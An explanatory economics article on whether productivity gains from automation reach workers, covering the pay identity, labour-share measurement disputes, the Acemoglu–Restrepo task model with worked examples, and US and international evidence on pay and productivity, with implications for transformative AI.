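# Do Productivity Gains from Automation Reach Workers? The Evidence, and What It Implies for Transformative AI

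## What it means for productivity gains to reach workers

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people used to do. It usually lets an economy produce more from each hour of work. The gains may go to employees as higher pay, to owners as higher profits, to customers as lower prices, or to governments as more tax revenue. Economists have argued for two centuries about how these gains are divided. The argument matters more now that companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that could do most paid work.

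Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In the United States, output per hour and hourly pay rose together for several decades from the 1940s but have diverged since the 1970s. Brill and colleagues (2017) at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics compared the two in 183 industries from 1987 to 2015. When they adjusted pay for consumer prices, productivity grew faster than pay in 83% of the industries. When they adjusted the same pay data for the prices of what each industry sold, the gap shrank in 87% of the industries that had shown one.

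Economists also dispute how strongly pay responds to productivity. In "Productivity and Pay: Is the Link Broken?", Anna Stansbury and Larry Summers argued that much of the link still holds. The Economic Policy Institute, a US research group concerned with the pay of ordinary workers, replied that the paper made "oversized claims" and that small changes in its treatment of unemployment substantially weakened some of the results.

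### The terms

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. Machines raise it, but so do better management, more skilled workers and fuller use of existing capacity. A rise in productivity is therefore not by itself evidence of automation.

Real compensation is wages plus benefits, adjusted for inflation. US statisticians' measure of pay includes bonuses, severance pay, employers' pension contributions and the proceeds of some stock options (Giandrea and Sprague, 2017, *Estimating the U.S. labor share*).

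The labour share is the part of an economy's, industry's or firm's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Statisticians calculate it by dividing total compensation by the value of output in the same period. The usual US figure covers businesses outside farming, about three quarters of the economy. It omits government and non-profit organisations because statisticians estimate their output largely from wages, which would push the share towards 100%. The income of the self-employed is harder to classify because it combines pay for work with a return on what they own. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that they earn the same hourly pay as employees. Giandrea and Sprague point out that this assumption implied negative capital income for the self-employed in 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987.

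Capital income is what owners receive for the buildings, machines, software and other assets used in production. It is smaller than the share of output that doesn't go to labour, because some of that share replaces worn-out equipment and is nobody's income, and some goes to governments in taxes on production. The Tax Foundation, a US tax policy research group, makes this point against the idea that capital now takes half of American income. It calculates that capital's share of net income is 31.7%, even if all the income of the self-employed counts as capital income.

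Economists divide capital income into the normal return, which is roughly what the same money would earn in another investment of similar risk, and any profit above that. The extra profit usually comes from something competitors cannot copy or undercut, such as a patent or a dominant market position. Official figures do not separate the two. For corporations, the Bureau calculates the rate of return from observed capital income, so any extra profit makes the return look higher.

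Transformative AI is AI able to do most economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or larger. The comparison with past revolutions goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) notes that the term is defined by effects rather than by abilities, as artificial general intelligence is. It also points out a weakness in definitions that count tasks, such as the investor Vinod Khosla's threshold of 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. People have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks they did in 1800, yet most adults still work. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the published version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), defines transformative AI as AI that raises growth in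 total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) to at least three to five times its historical average.

### The pay identity

Suppose that employers together pay W in a year for H hours of work, and that these hours yield a quantity of output Y, which sells at a price P. The labour share is then W/(P × Y). Average pay per hour, adjusted for the price of output, is W/(P × H). Multiply and divide that last expression by Y, and it becomes

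W/(P × H) = [W/(P × Y)] × (Y/H)

or, in words, average real compensation per hour = labour share × output per hour. The equation is an identity. It follows from the definitions and holds whatever made the numbers move, so nobody can use it alone to show that automation caused anything.

If an hour of work yields $100 of output and the labour share is 60%, pay is $60. If productivity then rises by 10% while the labour share falls to 57%, pay becomes 57% of $110, or $62.70, a rise of 4.5%. The part of output that does not go to labour grows from $40 to $47.30, about 18%. With an unchanged labour share, pay would have risen to $66. Pass-through, the fraction of a productivity gain that appears in workers' pay, is 27% here when measured in dollars ($2.70 out of $10) and 45% when measured in growth rates (4.5% against 10%). Studies use both measures.

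Pay can therefore rise while the labour share falls. In this example, average pay would fall only if the share dropped below 54.5%. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), US productivity rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter and hourly compensation, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 0.7%, while the labour share fell to its lowest level since the series began in 1947.

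Software publishing is a more extreme case. Brill and colleagues found that labour's share of the industry's revenue fell from 53% to 30% between 1987 and 2015. Workers' hourly pay still rose by 2.2% a year after adjusting for consumer prices, while productivity grew by 11.6% a year. A rising labour share can be a sign of decline. Among publishers of newspapers, books and directories, it rose from 29% to 36% while output and productivity shrank.

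The arithmetic also applies to transformative AI. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) summarises a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which labour's share of income approaches zero even though people keep some economic role. Whether pay falls in that case depends on how much output per hour grows. If labour's share drops from 60% to 6%, average hourly pay stays the same when output per hour grows tenfold and falls when output per hour grows less.

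The identity holds exactly only if the same price index adjusts both pay and output, but workers care about the prices of what they buy. If P is the price index for business output and C is the consumer price index, pay in consumer prices is labour share × output per hour × P/C. Pay therefore lags behind productivity when consumer prices rise faster than output prices, even if the labour share stays constant. In the United States between 1990 and 2000, real hourly pay grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than productivity, although the labour share rose slightly, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in the compensation–productivity gap*. The difference between the price indexes accounts for the whole gap.

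### Four questions that people confuse

"Do the gains reach workers?" can mean at least four things, and the answers can differ for the same country in the same year.

1. Does average pay rise? In the example above it does, by 4.5%.
2. Does average pay rise as fast as productivity? In the example it does not. With a single price index, this is the same as asking whether the labour share holds steady.
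3. Does the pay of the typical worker rise? The typical worker is the median one, with as many people earning more as earning less. The labour share is no help here because, as Giandrea and Sprague note, it includes a chief executive's compensation along with a low-wage worker's. Suppose that nine workers earn $50 an hour and a tenth earns $150, for an average of $60. If the tenth gets the entire raise and now earns $177, the average climbs to $62.70 and the median stays at $50.
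4. Do displaced workers recover? People who lose their jobs drop out of average pay altogether. If three of the workers on $50 are dismissed before anyone gets a raise, the average among the remaining seven goes up from $60 to about $64. To find out what happened to the other three, researchers have to follow individuals for years and compare them with similar people who kept their jobs.

Economists who say that automation has made workers richer usually mean that average pay has risen over several decades. Average pay can rise even if typical pay lags behind productivity and some groups of displaced workers never regain their former earnings.

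### How a gain can arrive

Productivity gains reach workers most directly through higher wages. Employers raise wages when they compete for people whose work has become more valuable, or when workers can bargain for a share of the firm's profit.

Productivity gains can reach workers more through lower prices than through higher wages in the industry that automates. According to Brill and colleagues, productivity in US computer manufacturing rose by 16.0% a year from 1987 to 2015. Hourly pay in the industry rose by 14.0% a year when adjusted for the falling price of computers, but fell by 3.4% a year when adjusted for consumer prices. Most of the gain went to the people and businesses that bought computers, including workers in other industries. Households benefit from lower prices in proportion to what they spend on the cheaper goods and on products made with them, so cheaper computers do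 little for a family that spends most of its income on rent.

Workers can also take a gain as shorter hours. Someone whose hourly pay rises by 4.5% can earn in a little over 38 hours what they used to earn in 40. This gain shows up in statistics on hourly pay but not in those on annual earnings. Shorter hours without a rise in hourly pay don't count as this kind of gain, because the worker earns less.

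The other two channels are asset ownership and taxes with transfers, and the labour share mostly excludes both. Workers who own shares, directly or through a pension fund, receive some of the capital income. An employer's contribution to the fund counts as compensation, but the fund's later earnings do not. Governments can tax the gain, whoever receives it, and pay for benefits or public services. Employers' contributions to social insurance count as compensation, but a benefit that the state funds by taxing profits does not, even if the same person receives the same amount. A country could in principle have a low labour share and well-off workers if workers owned much of the capital or had a secure claim on the tax revenue.

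### Why economists expected a constant share

British data from the early twentieth century suggested that labour's share of income was stable, although David Ricardo had expected in 1817 that the division of income between land, capital and labour would change as an economy developed. The statistician Arthur Bowley, working with Josiah Stamp, found that labour's share in 1924 was close to that of 1911. In 1937 Bowley asserted that the share was constant, which economists came to call Bowley's law. John Maynard Keynes described the stability in 1939 as "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics. It was surprising because production techniques and capital per worker had changed so much.

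In 1957 Nicholas Kaldor included labour's constant share of income among what economists now call Kaldor's stylised facts, broad regularities that a theory of growth should reproduce. In his account, output per worker and capital per worker grow steadily, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the shares of income going to labour and capital stay roughly level.

The standard model of production already implied this result. In 1928, Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas proposed that output depends on capital K and labour L as Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where A stands for technology and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If competition sets the wage equal to what one more hour of work adds to output, the wage is (1−α) × Y/L, and total wages are always the fraction 1−α of output. When machines get cheaper, firms buy just enough more of them to keep capital's share of income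 the same.

The pay identity implies that average pay grows exactly as fast as productivity when labor's share of income is constant. Economists who accepted Bowley's law, which holds that this share is constant, therefore had little reason to worry about whether gains would reach workers on average, although the law did not apply to the pay of the median worker or of displaced workers.

Robert Solow doubted the constancy of labour's share of income as early as 1958, after examining how the share moved within individual industries. Later figures support his doubt. The US share stayed at about 62% from 1950 to 2001, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics (2016) summary of work by the economist Roc Armenter, but only because a fall in manufacturing happened to offset a rise in services. Keynes had called the stability "a bit of a miracle". It ended after 2001, and the share fell to about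 56% by 2014, according to the same summary. If the constancy came from offsetting trends in different industries, it gives little assurance about a technology that can affect manufacturing and services together.

### What each kind of evidence can show

National statistics can show whether average pay has kept up with productivity across the whole economy, but they can't isolate the effect of automation because too much else changes at the same time. Industry data show where labour's share of income fell. Firm data can show whether it fell within companies or because sales moved to companies that had always paid out little of their income in wages. Studies of firms before and after they install robots come closer to establishing cause and effect, though they can miss effects on workers at competing firms and lower prices for customers. Historical cases let researchers follow a technology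 for decades, but wage records are patchy and institutions were unlike today's. Experiments that randomly assign access to generative AI tools, which produce text or code on request, can measure the effect on output well, but most are too short for wages to adjust. Payroll records cover jobs and pay but lack random assignment. There are no data yet on AI that can do most work, so economists rely on models, whose results depend heavily on whether some necessary tasks remain that only people can do.

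## How automation can raise or lower pay in the task model

Average hourly pay equals output per hour times labour's share of output. Automation tends to raise output per hour but shrink labour's share, so average pay can rise or fall. Many economists work out which will happen using the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in a series of papers from 2016 onwards.

### The older view

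Economists long modeled new technology as making all workers or all machines more productive at what they already do. Output is then Y = F(A_K × K, A_L × L), where K is capital, L is hours of work, and A_K and A_L are the productivity of each. Doubling A_K has the same effect on output as doubling the number of machines.

If automation worked like this, it could not lower wages, because more effective capital per worker makes an hour of work more valuable. *Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) shows that a 1% rise in A_K raises the wage by s_K/ε percent, where s_K is capital's share of income and ε is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, both of which are positive. A rise in A_L also raises the wage unless ε is smaller than s_K, which is unlikely because s_K is about 0.3 to 0.4 and most estimates of ε lie between 0.5 and 1. With ε below 1, a rise in A_K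 would also raise labour's share of income.

Acemoglu and Restrepo objected that this misses what automation does. A welding robot takes over the welding, rather than making welders better at it or improving the machines a factory already has.

### Tasks, machines and the labour share

Making a shirt involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing and transport. People can do all of these tasks, and machines or software can do some. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) places all the tasks in an industry on a scale from N−1 to N. The higher a task is on the scale, the greater people's advantage over machines. Machines can do every task up to a point I, and firms use them for those tasks because they are cheaper than people. People do the tasks between I and N.

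Automation raises I. New tasks for people raise N, which moves the whole scale up: people gain a task at the top, and an old task that machines did drops out at the bottom. The labour share is

s_L = 1 / (1 + [(1 − Γ)/Γ] × [(R/A_K)/(W/A_L)]^(1−σ))

- Γ is the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at their tasks. It falls when I rises and rises when N rises.
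- W/A_L is the wage divided by workers' productivity, and R/A_K is the cost of renting capital divided by capital's productivity. Their ratio shows how expensive machines are compared with people.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In this model it is also the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ is above 1, cheaper machines draw spending towards the tasks they do and the labour share falls. If σ is below 1, the labour share rises. If σ is exactly 1, each task takes a fixed part of spending and the labour share is simply Γ, which then equals N − I.

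In the older view, only the relative cost of machines and people could change the labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo added a term, Γ, for how tasks are divided between people and machines. Automation changes the labour share mainly by changing Γ.

Automation always lowers the labour share of the industry that adopts it, whatever the value of σ. When a firm automates a task, its spending on that task goes to the owners of machines instead of to workers. If σ is below 1, the task also takes up less of total spending once it is cheaper, which leaves more for the tasks that people still do. But Restrepo showed in *Automation* (2023) that this only partly offsets the loss in labour share. Automation can therefore explain a falling labour share even if σ is below 1, as many estimates find. The older view could not easily explain how machines would cause that fall with σ below 1.

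This result applies to the firms and industries that automate. The effect on the whole economy's labour share is harder to determine, because automation can also change the general level of wages and move sales between firms and industries.

### Productivity, displacement and reinstatement

Acemoglu and Restrepo measure labour demand by the wage bill, the total that employers pay for work. It equals output times the labour share. If employment is fixed, any change in the wage bill is a change in pay. Otherwise, some of it is a change in employment.

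Automation has two opposite effects on the wage bill. When machines take over tasks that people did, demand for labour falls, which is called the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper and output larger, which raises demand for labour in the remaining human tasks. This is the productivity effect. It is proportional to the money firms save by replacing people, and it may not be larger than the displacement effect.

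New tasks that people do better than machines raise demand for labour, which is called the reinstatement effect. They also raise productivity, so in this model they increase both the labour share and labour demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that the labour share stayed stable for long periods because new tasks offset automation, which alone would have steadily reduced it.

Automation in one industry may also shift spending to others, which raises labour demand if those industries pay out more of their income to workers. This is called the composition effect. In the United States, labour's share of agricultural income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual work. Total labour demand still grew, even though agriculture made up about a third of the economy, because production and jobs moved to manufacturing and other industry.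 Labour's share was higher there, and it rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute that rise to new factory jobs, although labour shares alone cannot rule out other causes, such as stronger competition for workers.

### A worked example

An example economy has 100 equally important tasks, of which people do 60 and machines do 40. The elasticity σ is 1, so each task accounts for 1% of spending and the labour share is 60%. The amount of capital and the number of workers are fixed, and workers who lose a task move to another.

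Machines now take over five of the 60 human tasks, and the labour share falls to 55%. Pay holds steady only if 55% of the new output equals 60% of the old, so output would have to grow by 60/55 − 1, or about 9%.

Suppose that machines do each of the five tasks for 30% less than workers at the time firms automate it. With σ at 1, the logarithm of output rises by the tasks' share of spending times the logarithm of the cost ratio, which is 0.05 × ln(1/0.7) = 0.018, so output grows by only about 1.8%. If output was 100 before, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of capital, it is now 101.8, with 56.0 going to workers and 45.8 to owners. Pay falls by 6.7% even though output rises, because the displaced workers crowd into the remaining 55 tasks, where each extra hour of work adds less.

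Larger savings change the result:

| Cost saving on the five tasks | Change in output | New labour share | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.5% | 55% | −7.8% |
| 30% | +1.8% | 55% | −6.7% |
| 60% | +4.7% | 55% | −4.0% |
| 90% | +12.2% | 55% | +2.9% |

Automation leaves pay unchanged when machines are about 82% cheaper than workers. New tasks for workers can also restore pay. If five new human tasks replace five that machines did, the labour share returns to 60%. Workers then receive their old share of a larger output, so if machines are 30% cheaper than workers, pay is at least 1.8% higher than before automation.

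Setting σ to 1 simplifies the arithmetic, but the result does not depend on it. Acemoglu and Restrepo give an example with σ at 0.7 in which displacement outweighs the productivity effect when the capital stock is worth about three years of output, roughly the US level.

### So-so automation and high wages

In the 10% and 30% rows of the table, machines are just good enough for firms to buy them. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so" because they displace workers but save firms little money, so their productivity effect is small. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human representatives although people generally consider it poor. In the model, a mediocre machine is worse for wages than a highly productive one that takes over the same tasks, contrary to a common fear.

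Tax rules can make the problem worse. If a government subsidises equipment and taxes employment, a firm may profit from automating a task even when the machine saves the economy almost nothing.

So-so automation can improve with time. Once machines do a task, making them better at it displaces nobody, because workers no longer do that task. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the deepening of automation, and it always raises wages in their model. If the machines in the 30% row later become seven times as productive, the economy matches the 90% row and pay ends 2.9% above its original level. Pay stays below that original level until the machines have improved enough, and the model does not determine how long that takes.

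Automation is also better for workers when wages are high, because the machine saves more. Suppose a machine does a task for $14 and a worker does it for $20, a saving of 30%. If labour is scarcer and the worker costs $28, the same machine saves 50%. In the example above, raising the saving from 30% to 50% leaves the displacement effect unchanged, but output grows by 3.5% instead of 1.8%, and pay falls by 5.1% instead of 6.7%. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may explain why automation seems to have been better for labour demand in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing quickly, than in the United States. These countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

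### When the assumptions change

The fall in average pay is the result most sensitive to the assumptions, because it depends heavily on capital being fixed. When machines can do more tasks, demand for capital rises and so does its return, which encourages investment. Restrepo notes that if investors supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged cost (fully elastic supply), automation that saves money must raise average wages. In the worked example, a 30% saving lowers pay by 6.7% while capital is fixed. Once investors have built enough machines to bring the rental cost back to its old level, pay is about 4% higher than at the start, though the labour share is still 55%.

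Whether pay rises or falls therefore depends largely on how fast capital grows relative to the pace of automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models this race, including cases in which machines eventually do every task.

Some workers can lose even if average pay rises, which a model with only one type of worker cannot show. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) analyses an economy with many groups of workers who are good at different tasks. When machines take over one group's tasks, its members compete for other groups' tasks, which spreads part of the wage loss to those groups. With elastic capital, a group's real wage falls only if its members cannot easily move to other tasks and the cost savings from automation are small. If they can move easily, all wages rise together. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) finds that inequality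 between skill groups rises during transitions driven by new tasks as well as those driven by automation.

Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that, contrary to a popular idea, technology can hurt workers even when it "augments" them instead of replacing them. A better drill, for example, makes a worker more productive only at drilling. If customers want little more drilling than before, firms need fewer hours of it, and drillers' wages can fall.

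The model also assumes competitive markets. Wage bargaining is not a serious problem for the model as long as employers still decide how many people to hire at the resulting wage. Changes in monopsony power (an employer's ability to underpay workers who have few alternatives) or in markups (the ratio of price to the cost of one more unit) are a bigger problem, because either can lower the labour share without any automation. An economist using the model to interpret the data would mistake that fall for displacement.

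New tasks are the hardest part to predict. In the simplest version of the model, the economist chooses the rate at which they appear. *The Race between Man and Machine* lets companies direct their research towards either automation or new tasks, depending on which is more profitable. It still assumes that people will be better than machines at the new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention automated detection as a new task that suited machines from the beginning, and capable AI could make such cases common. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that every group of workers has some tasks that neither machines nor other workers can do. This rules out technology making any group of workers completely redundant, so their results do not cover AI that can do all work.

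### Is a lower labour share good for wages?

Pay can rise while the labour share falls, as the 90% row of the table shows. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reports the same combination in a model fitted to economic data, although wages rise there only if AI complements labour. The economist David Autor and the independent researcher B.N. Kausik go further in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), arguing that a decline in the labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them.

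They start from the identity that hourly pay equals the labour share times output per hour. A higher labour share gives workers more of each unit of output, but it may come with less output per hour. Pay may therefore peak at some labour share between 0 and 100%, where a further 1% rise in the share would reduce output per hour by exactly 1%. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output, this wage-maximising labour share depends only on capital per hour worked.

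Autor and Kausik then fitted a standard production function to data for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for eleven other industrialised countries from 1995 to about 2021. They estimate that the labour share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve. In the United States, a 1% fall in the share, such as from 60% to 59.4%, would raise wages by an estimated 2.4%. They calculate that the falling labour share produced about 16% of US real wage growth over the period. The share rose slightly in the other countries, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

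These estimates depend on why the labour share declined. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that if companies reduced it by using market power, wages would fall. They hold total factor productivity fixed when they calculate how a change in the labour share affects pay. In the task model, however, the effect on pay depends on how productive the new machines are. In the worked example, a mediocre machine and an excellent one both reduce the labour share to 55%, but pay falls by 6.7% with the mediocre machine and rises by 2.9% with the excellent one. The labour share and capital per hour are not enough to tell these cases apart.

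A more basic problem is that the predicted wage change depends on the units used to measure capital. When σ is 1, their formula implies that a 1% rise in the labour share changes wages by 1 − s_L × ln(k) percent, where s_L is the labour share and k is capital per hour worked. Take a labour share of 60% and $200 of capital per hour. With capital in dollars, ln(200) is 5.3, and a 1% fall in the labour share raises wages by about 2.2%. With the same capital in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2, ln(0.2) is −1.6, and the same fall lowers wages by about 2.0%, even though the economy is unchanged. The theorem holds for any given set of production functions, but the estimates for the twelve countries cannot establish whether more automation would raise pay. The task model avoids the problem because it compares what a worker and a machine cost for the same task, and the ratio of two costs has no units.

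## National statistics on labour's share and on pay

### The United States since 1947

Workers in US businesses outside farming received 52.7% of the value of what those businesses produced in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the peak at 66.2%, in the last quarter of 1960, so the share has since fallen by about a fifth. If the share were still 62%, about where it stood from 1950 to 2001, average hourly pay would be about 18% higher at today's output per hour.

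Most of the lasting decline came after 2000. The share also fell in the early 1970s, early 1980s and early 1990s but recovered each time, according to *Declining labor share measurement and causes* (2024), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The share did not recover after falling in the early 2000s, and from 2010 it stayed mostly between 54% and 57%.

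Labour's share has now dropped below that range. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported 53.8% for the last quarter of 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 the figure was 52.8%, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Changes of a few tenths of a point mean little, because the Bureau revises its estimates. Its index numbers from August 2026 imply a share of about 54.2% for the last quarter of 2025, 0.4 points above the first estimate.

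A separate measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. This share was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Employees are on course to receive less than half of gross domestic income in 2026 as a whole, which would be the only such year since 1929.

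The measures differ partly because the Bureau adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working, while the 49.6% figure excludes that income. They also cover different parts of the economy. Gross domestic income includes government and non-profit organisations, which raise labour's share, and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which lowers it because that rent generates hardly any wages.

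Each measure can mislead. The Bureau's measure depends on an assumption about the pay of the self-employed, and the employee measure rises whenever people close their own businesses and take jobs, even if nobody earns more. But the employee measure needs no such assumption, so the assumption cannot explain why both measures are so low in 2026.

### Other countries

Labour's share has fallen in most large economies. In *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2024), Loukas Karabarbounis examined the 16 largest economies as of 2015 and, according to Conversable Economist, found that the share had declined in 13 of them, including the United States, Germany, Japan, China, India and Mexico. It rose in Brazil, the United Kingdom and Russia. He found no obvious relation between the declines and a country's region, income level or initial labour share. Purely national explanations are less convincing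 when the decline is this widespread. Weaker American unions, for example, cannot explain a fall in Italy or India.

*Decoupling of wages from productivity*, a paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covers roughly the two decades before the late 2010s. Labour shares fell in about two thirds of the countries it examines.

The worldwide fall is small compared with the American one. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, estimates that workers received 52.3% of the world's income in 2024, 1.6 percentage points less than two decades earlier, according to Dawn's *Labour income falls amid rising inequality* (2024). More than a third of the decline, 0.6 points, came between 2019 and 2022. Over the same two decades, output per hour rose by 58% and labour income by 53%, according to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of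 wealth* (2024). Most of the productivity gain therefore reached workers as a group, although these totals don't show which workers benefited.

Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that the ILO's measure includes the labour income of the self-employed. In poor countries, much of the workforce is self-employed and keeps few records, so the global figure depends heavily on modelling. A change of one or two percentage points in that figure is much less certain than the American decline.

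### Disputes over measurement

**Self-employed workers.** The Bureau's assumption about the pay of the self-employed gave implausible results in the 1980s and assigned a smaller part of their income to labour in later years. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), calculated that this change accounted for about a third of the decline in the headline share. Karabarbounis tried several alternatives, such as splitting business owners' income equally between labour and capital, or looking only at corporations. The share fell under all of them over the last couple of decades, but fell most under the method closest to the Bureau's.

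**Owners who take pay as profit.** Restricting the data to corporations does not fully separate pay from profit. Many American doctors, lawyers and car dealers own "pass-through" companies, which pay no corporate income tax; the owners pay personal income tax on the profits instead. Owners who work in these companies can often save tax by taking less salary and more profit, and national statistics then count some of the pay for their work as capital income. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (2022), used tax data to estimate that the growth of these companies explains about a third of the decline in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017. Most of this pay goes to people with high incomes, so counting it as labour income raises the average pay of American workers but barely changes the median.

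**Housing.** When house prices and rents rise, more of a country's income goes to homeowners and landlords, so labour's share falls even if companies divide their income as before. Matthew Rognlie's *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) found that housing accounts for the entire increase in capital's share of net income in large rich countries since 1948. Outside housing, capital's share fell until the 1970s and then rose by about as much.

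In *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* (2020), Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton found a related problem with international comparisons. The official corporate sector in the United States excludes the self-employed and most housing, but in many other countries it includes a good deal of both. After they adjusted for this difference, the labour share still fell in the United States but was roughly stable in most other large rich economies. This casts doubt on part of the worldwide pattern that Karabarbounis describes. The American decline remains, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series already excludes owner-occupied housing.

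**Depreciation.** Part of output only replaces machines and software that wear out. Suppose a company produces $100 of output, pays workers $60 and spends $10 on replacements. Labour's share is 60% of gross output and 67% of net output, the $90 left after replacements. If the company switches to equipment that wears out faster, replacements might rise to $15 and wages fall to $57. The gross share would then drop to 57%, but the net share would still be 67% ($57 of $85). Rognlie argued that the net share is the better guide to inequality, since nobody can consume income that goes to replacing machines. The distinction matters less in practice than in this example, as Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found in *Capital Depreciation and Labor Shares Around the World* (2014) that gross and net labour shares declined together in most countries.

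The largest correction concerns intangible investment, which is spending on non-physical assets such as software and research. US statisticians used to treat most of it as a running cost, like electricity. They reclassified software as investment in 1999, and research and artistic works in 2013, and revised the historical figures to match.

Suppose a company sells $100 of goods and pays $60 in wages, including $10 to programmers who write software for its own use. Under the old rules, its output was $100 and labour's share was 60%. The new rules also count the software as output, so output is $110 and labour's share is about 55%, although everyone earns the same as before. The extra $10 is recorded as capital income. The difference between the methods grows as companies spend more on software and research.

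Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng, in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), found that counting intellectual property products such as software as capital accounts for the entire long-run decline in the US labour share. Under the old accounting rules, the share has no downward trend. They also question whether all the added income belongs to capital, since some of it may reward the people who created the software.

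There is a good case for the new rules, however, because software can earn money for years and its owners keep most of that money. If the rules are right, the decline is real and reflects a shift towards assets that most workers don't own. The finding of Koh and colleagues is then better read as an explanation of the decline than as a reason to doubt it.

These corrections can't be added together because they apply to different measures and periods, and some overlap, so their sum would exceed the whole decline. The decline is best supported for the United States, but it could be a third smaller than the headline figure, or smaller still if one rejects the treatment of software. None of these slow changes can easily explain the drop of nearly two points within a year in 2026.

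### Whether pay still follows productivity

In *Growing inequalities, reflecting growing employer power* (2021), the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) calculated that productivity net of depreciation rose by 61.8% between 1979 and 2020, while the hourly pay of production and nonsupervisory workers rose by 17.5%. These workers make up about 80% of private-sector employees.

The gap between productivity and a typical worker's pay widened as high earners' pay grew faster than other people's, labour's share of income fell, and consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what businesses produce. In *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay* (2015), Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of EPI attributed more than two thirds of the gap between 1973 and 2014 to growing pay inequality and the falling labour share, and most of the rest to the difference in price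 growth.

Anna Stansbury and Larry Summers asked a different question. They wanted to know whether pay grows faster in periods when productivity grows faster, whatever has happened to the gap between their levels. Their regressions have roughly this form:

growth in pay = a + b × growth in productivity + c × unemployment

The coefficient b is the pass-through from productivity growth to pay growth. If b is 1, an extra percentage point of productivity growth comes with an extra point of pay growth, and if b is 0, it comes with no extra pay growth. The constant a captures steady influences on pay growth that don't depend on productivity. Stansbury and Summers smoothed the data over three years because pay may take time to respond, and they included unemployment because it affects workers' ability to get raises.

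For 1973 to 2016, they estimated that b was between 0.7 and 1 for both median and average pay, and between 0.4 and 0.7 for the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers, the group that EPI follows. The estimates are well above zero, but the lower range means that these workers may have missed more than half of any extra growth.

Pay growth can track productivity growth closely even as the gap between their levels widens. Suppose that pay always grows one percentage point a year more slowly than productivity. Pay then rises by 2% when productivity rises by 3%, and stagnates when productivity rises by 1%, so the coefficient b is exactly 1. Yet if productivity grows by 2% a year for 40 years, it ends up 121% higher and pay only 49% higher. EPI's figures measure the gap that has built up over time, while the regressions estimate how much faster pay has grown with each extra point of productivity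 growth.

The regressions are weaker evidence than the range of coefficients suggests. The 43 years contain only about 14 separate three-year periods. Recessions and booms also move pay and productivity together for reasons unrelated to technology, which is why EPI's objection to the treatment of unemployment matters. The regressions cover productivity growth of every kind, including growth from better management or more educated workers, so the link they measure may not hold for growth that comes mainly from replacing people.

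Stansbury and Summers also tested whether technology caused the gap. They reasoned that if it did, pay should fall behind faster when productivity grows faster. They found little evidence of this in postwar US data. The result counts against theories in which the same technology greatly raises productivity and takes income from workers. It is weaker evidence against so-so automation, which could widen the gap even when productivity grows slowly.

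*Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada* (2021), by Stansbury, Summers and Jacob Greenspon, finds that typical workers' pay fell well behind productivity in both countries but still grew faster when productivity did. The link was somewhat weaker in Canada. The paper suggests that extra productivity growth may raise pay more in a large, relatively closed economy, though two countries are too few to establish that.

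### Which workers and which prices

Median pay in the United States began to lag behind productivity around 1973, but average pay did so only from about 2000. Until then, the gap therefore opened mainly between high earners and other workers, and the division between workers and owners became important later. *Decoupling of wages from productivity* finds both changes in OECD countries, where labour shares and the ratio of median to average pay declined together. Leaving out sectors where the labour share depends on commodity or asset prices reduces its contribution to the gap.

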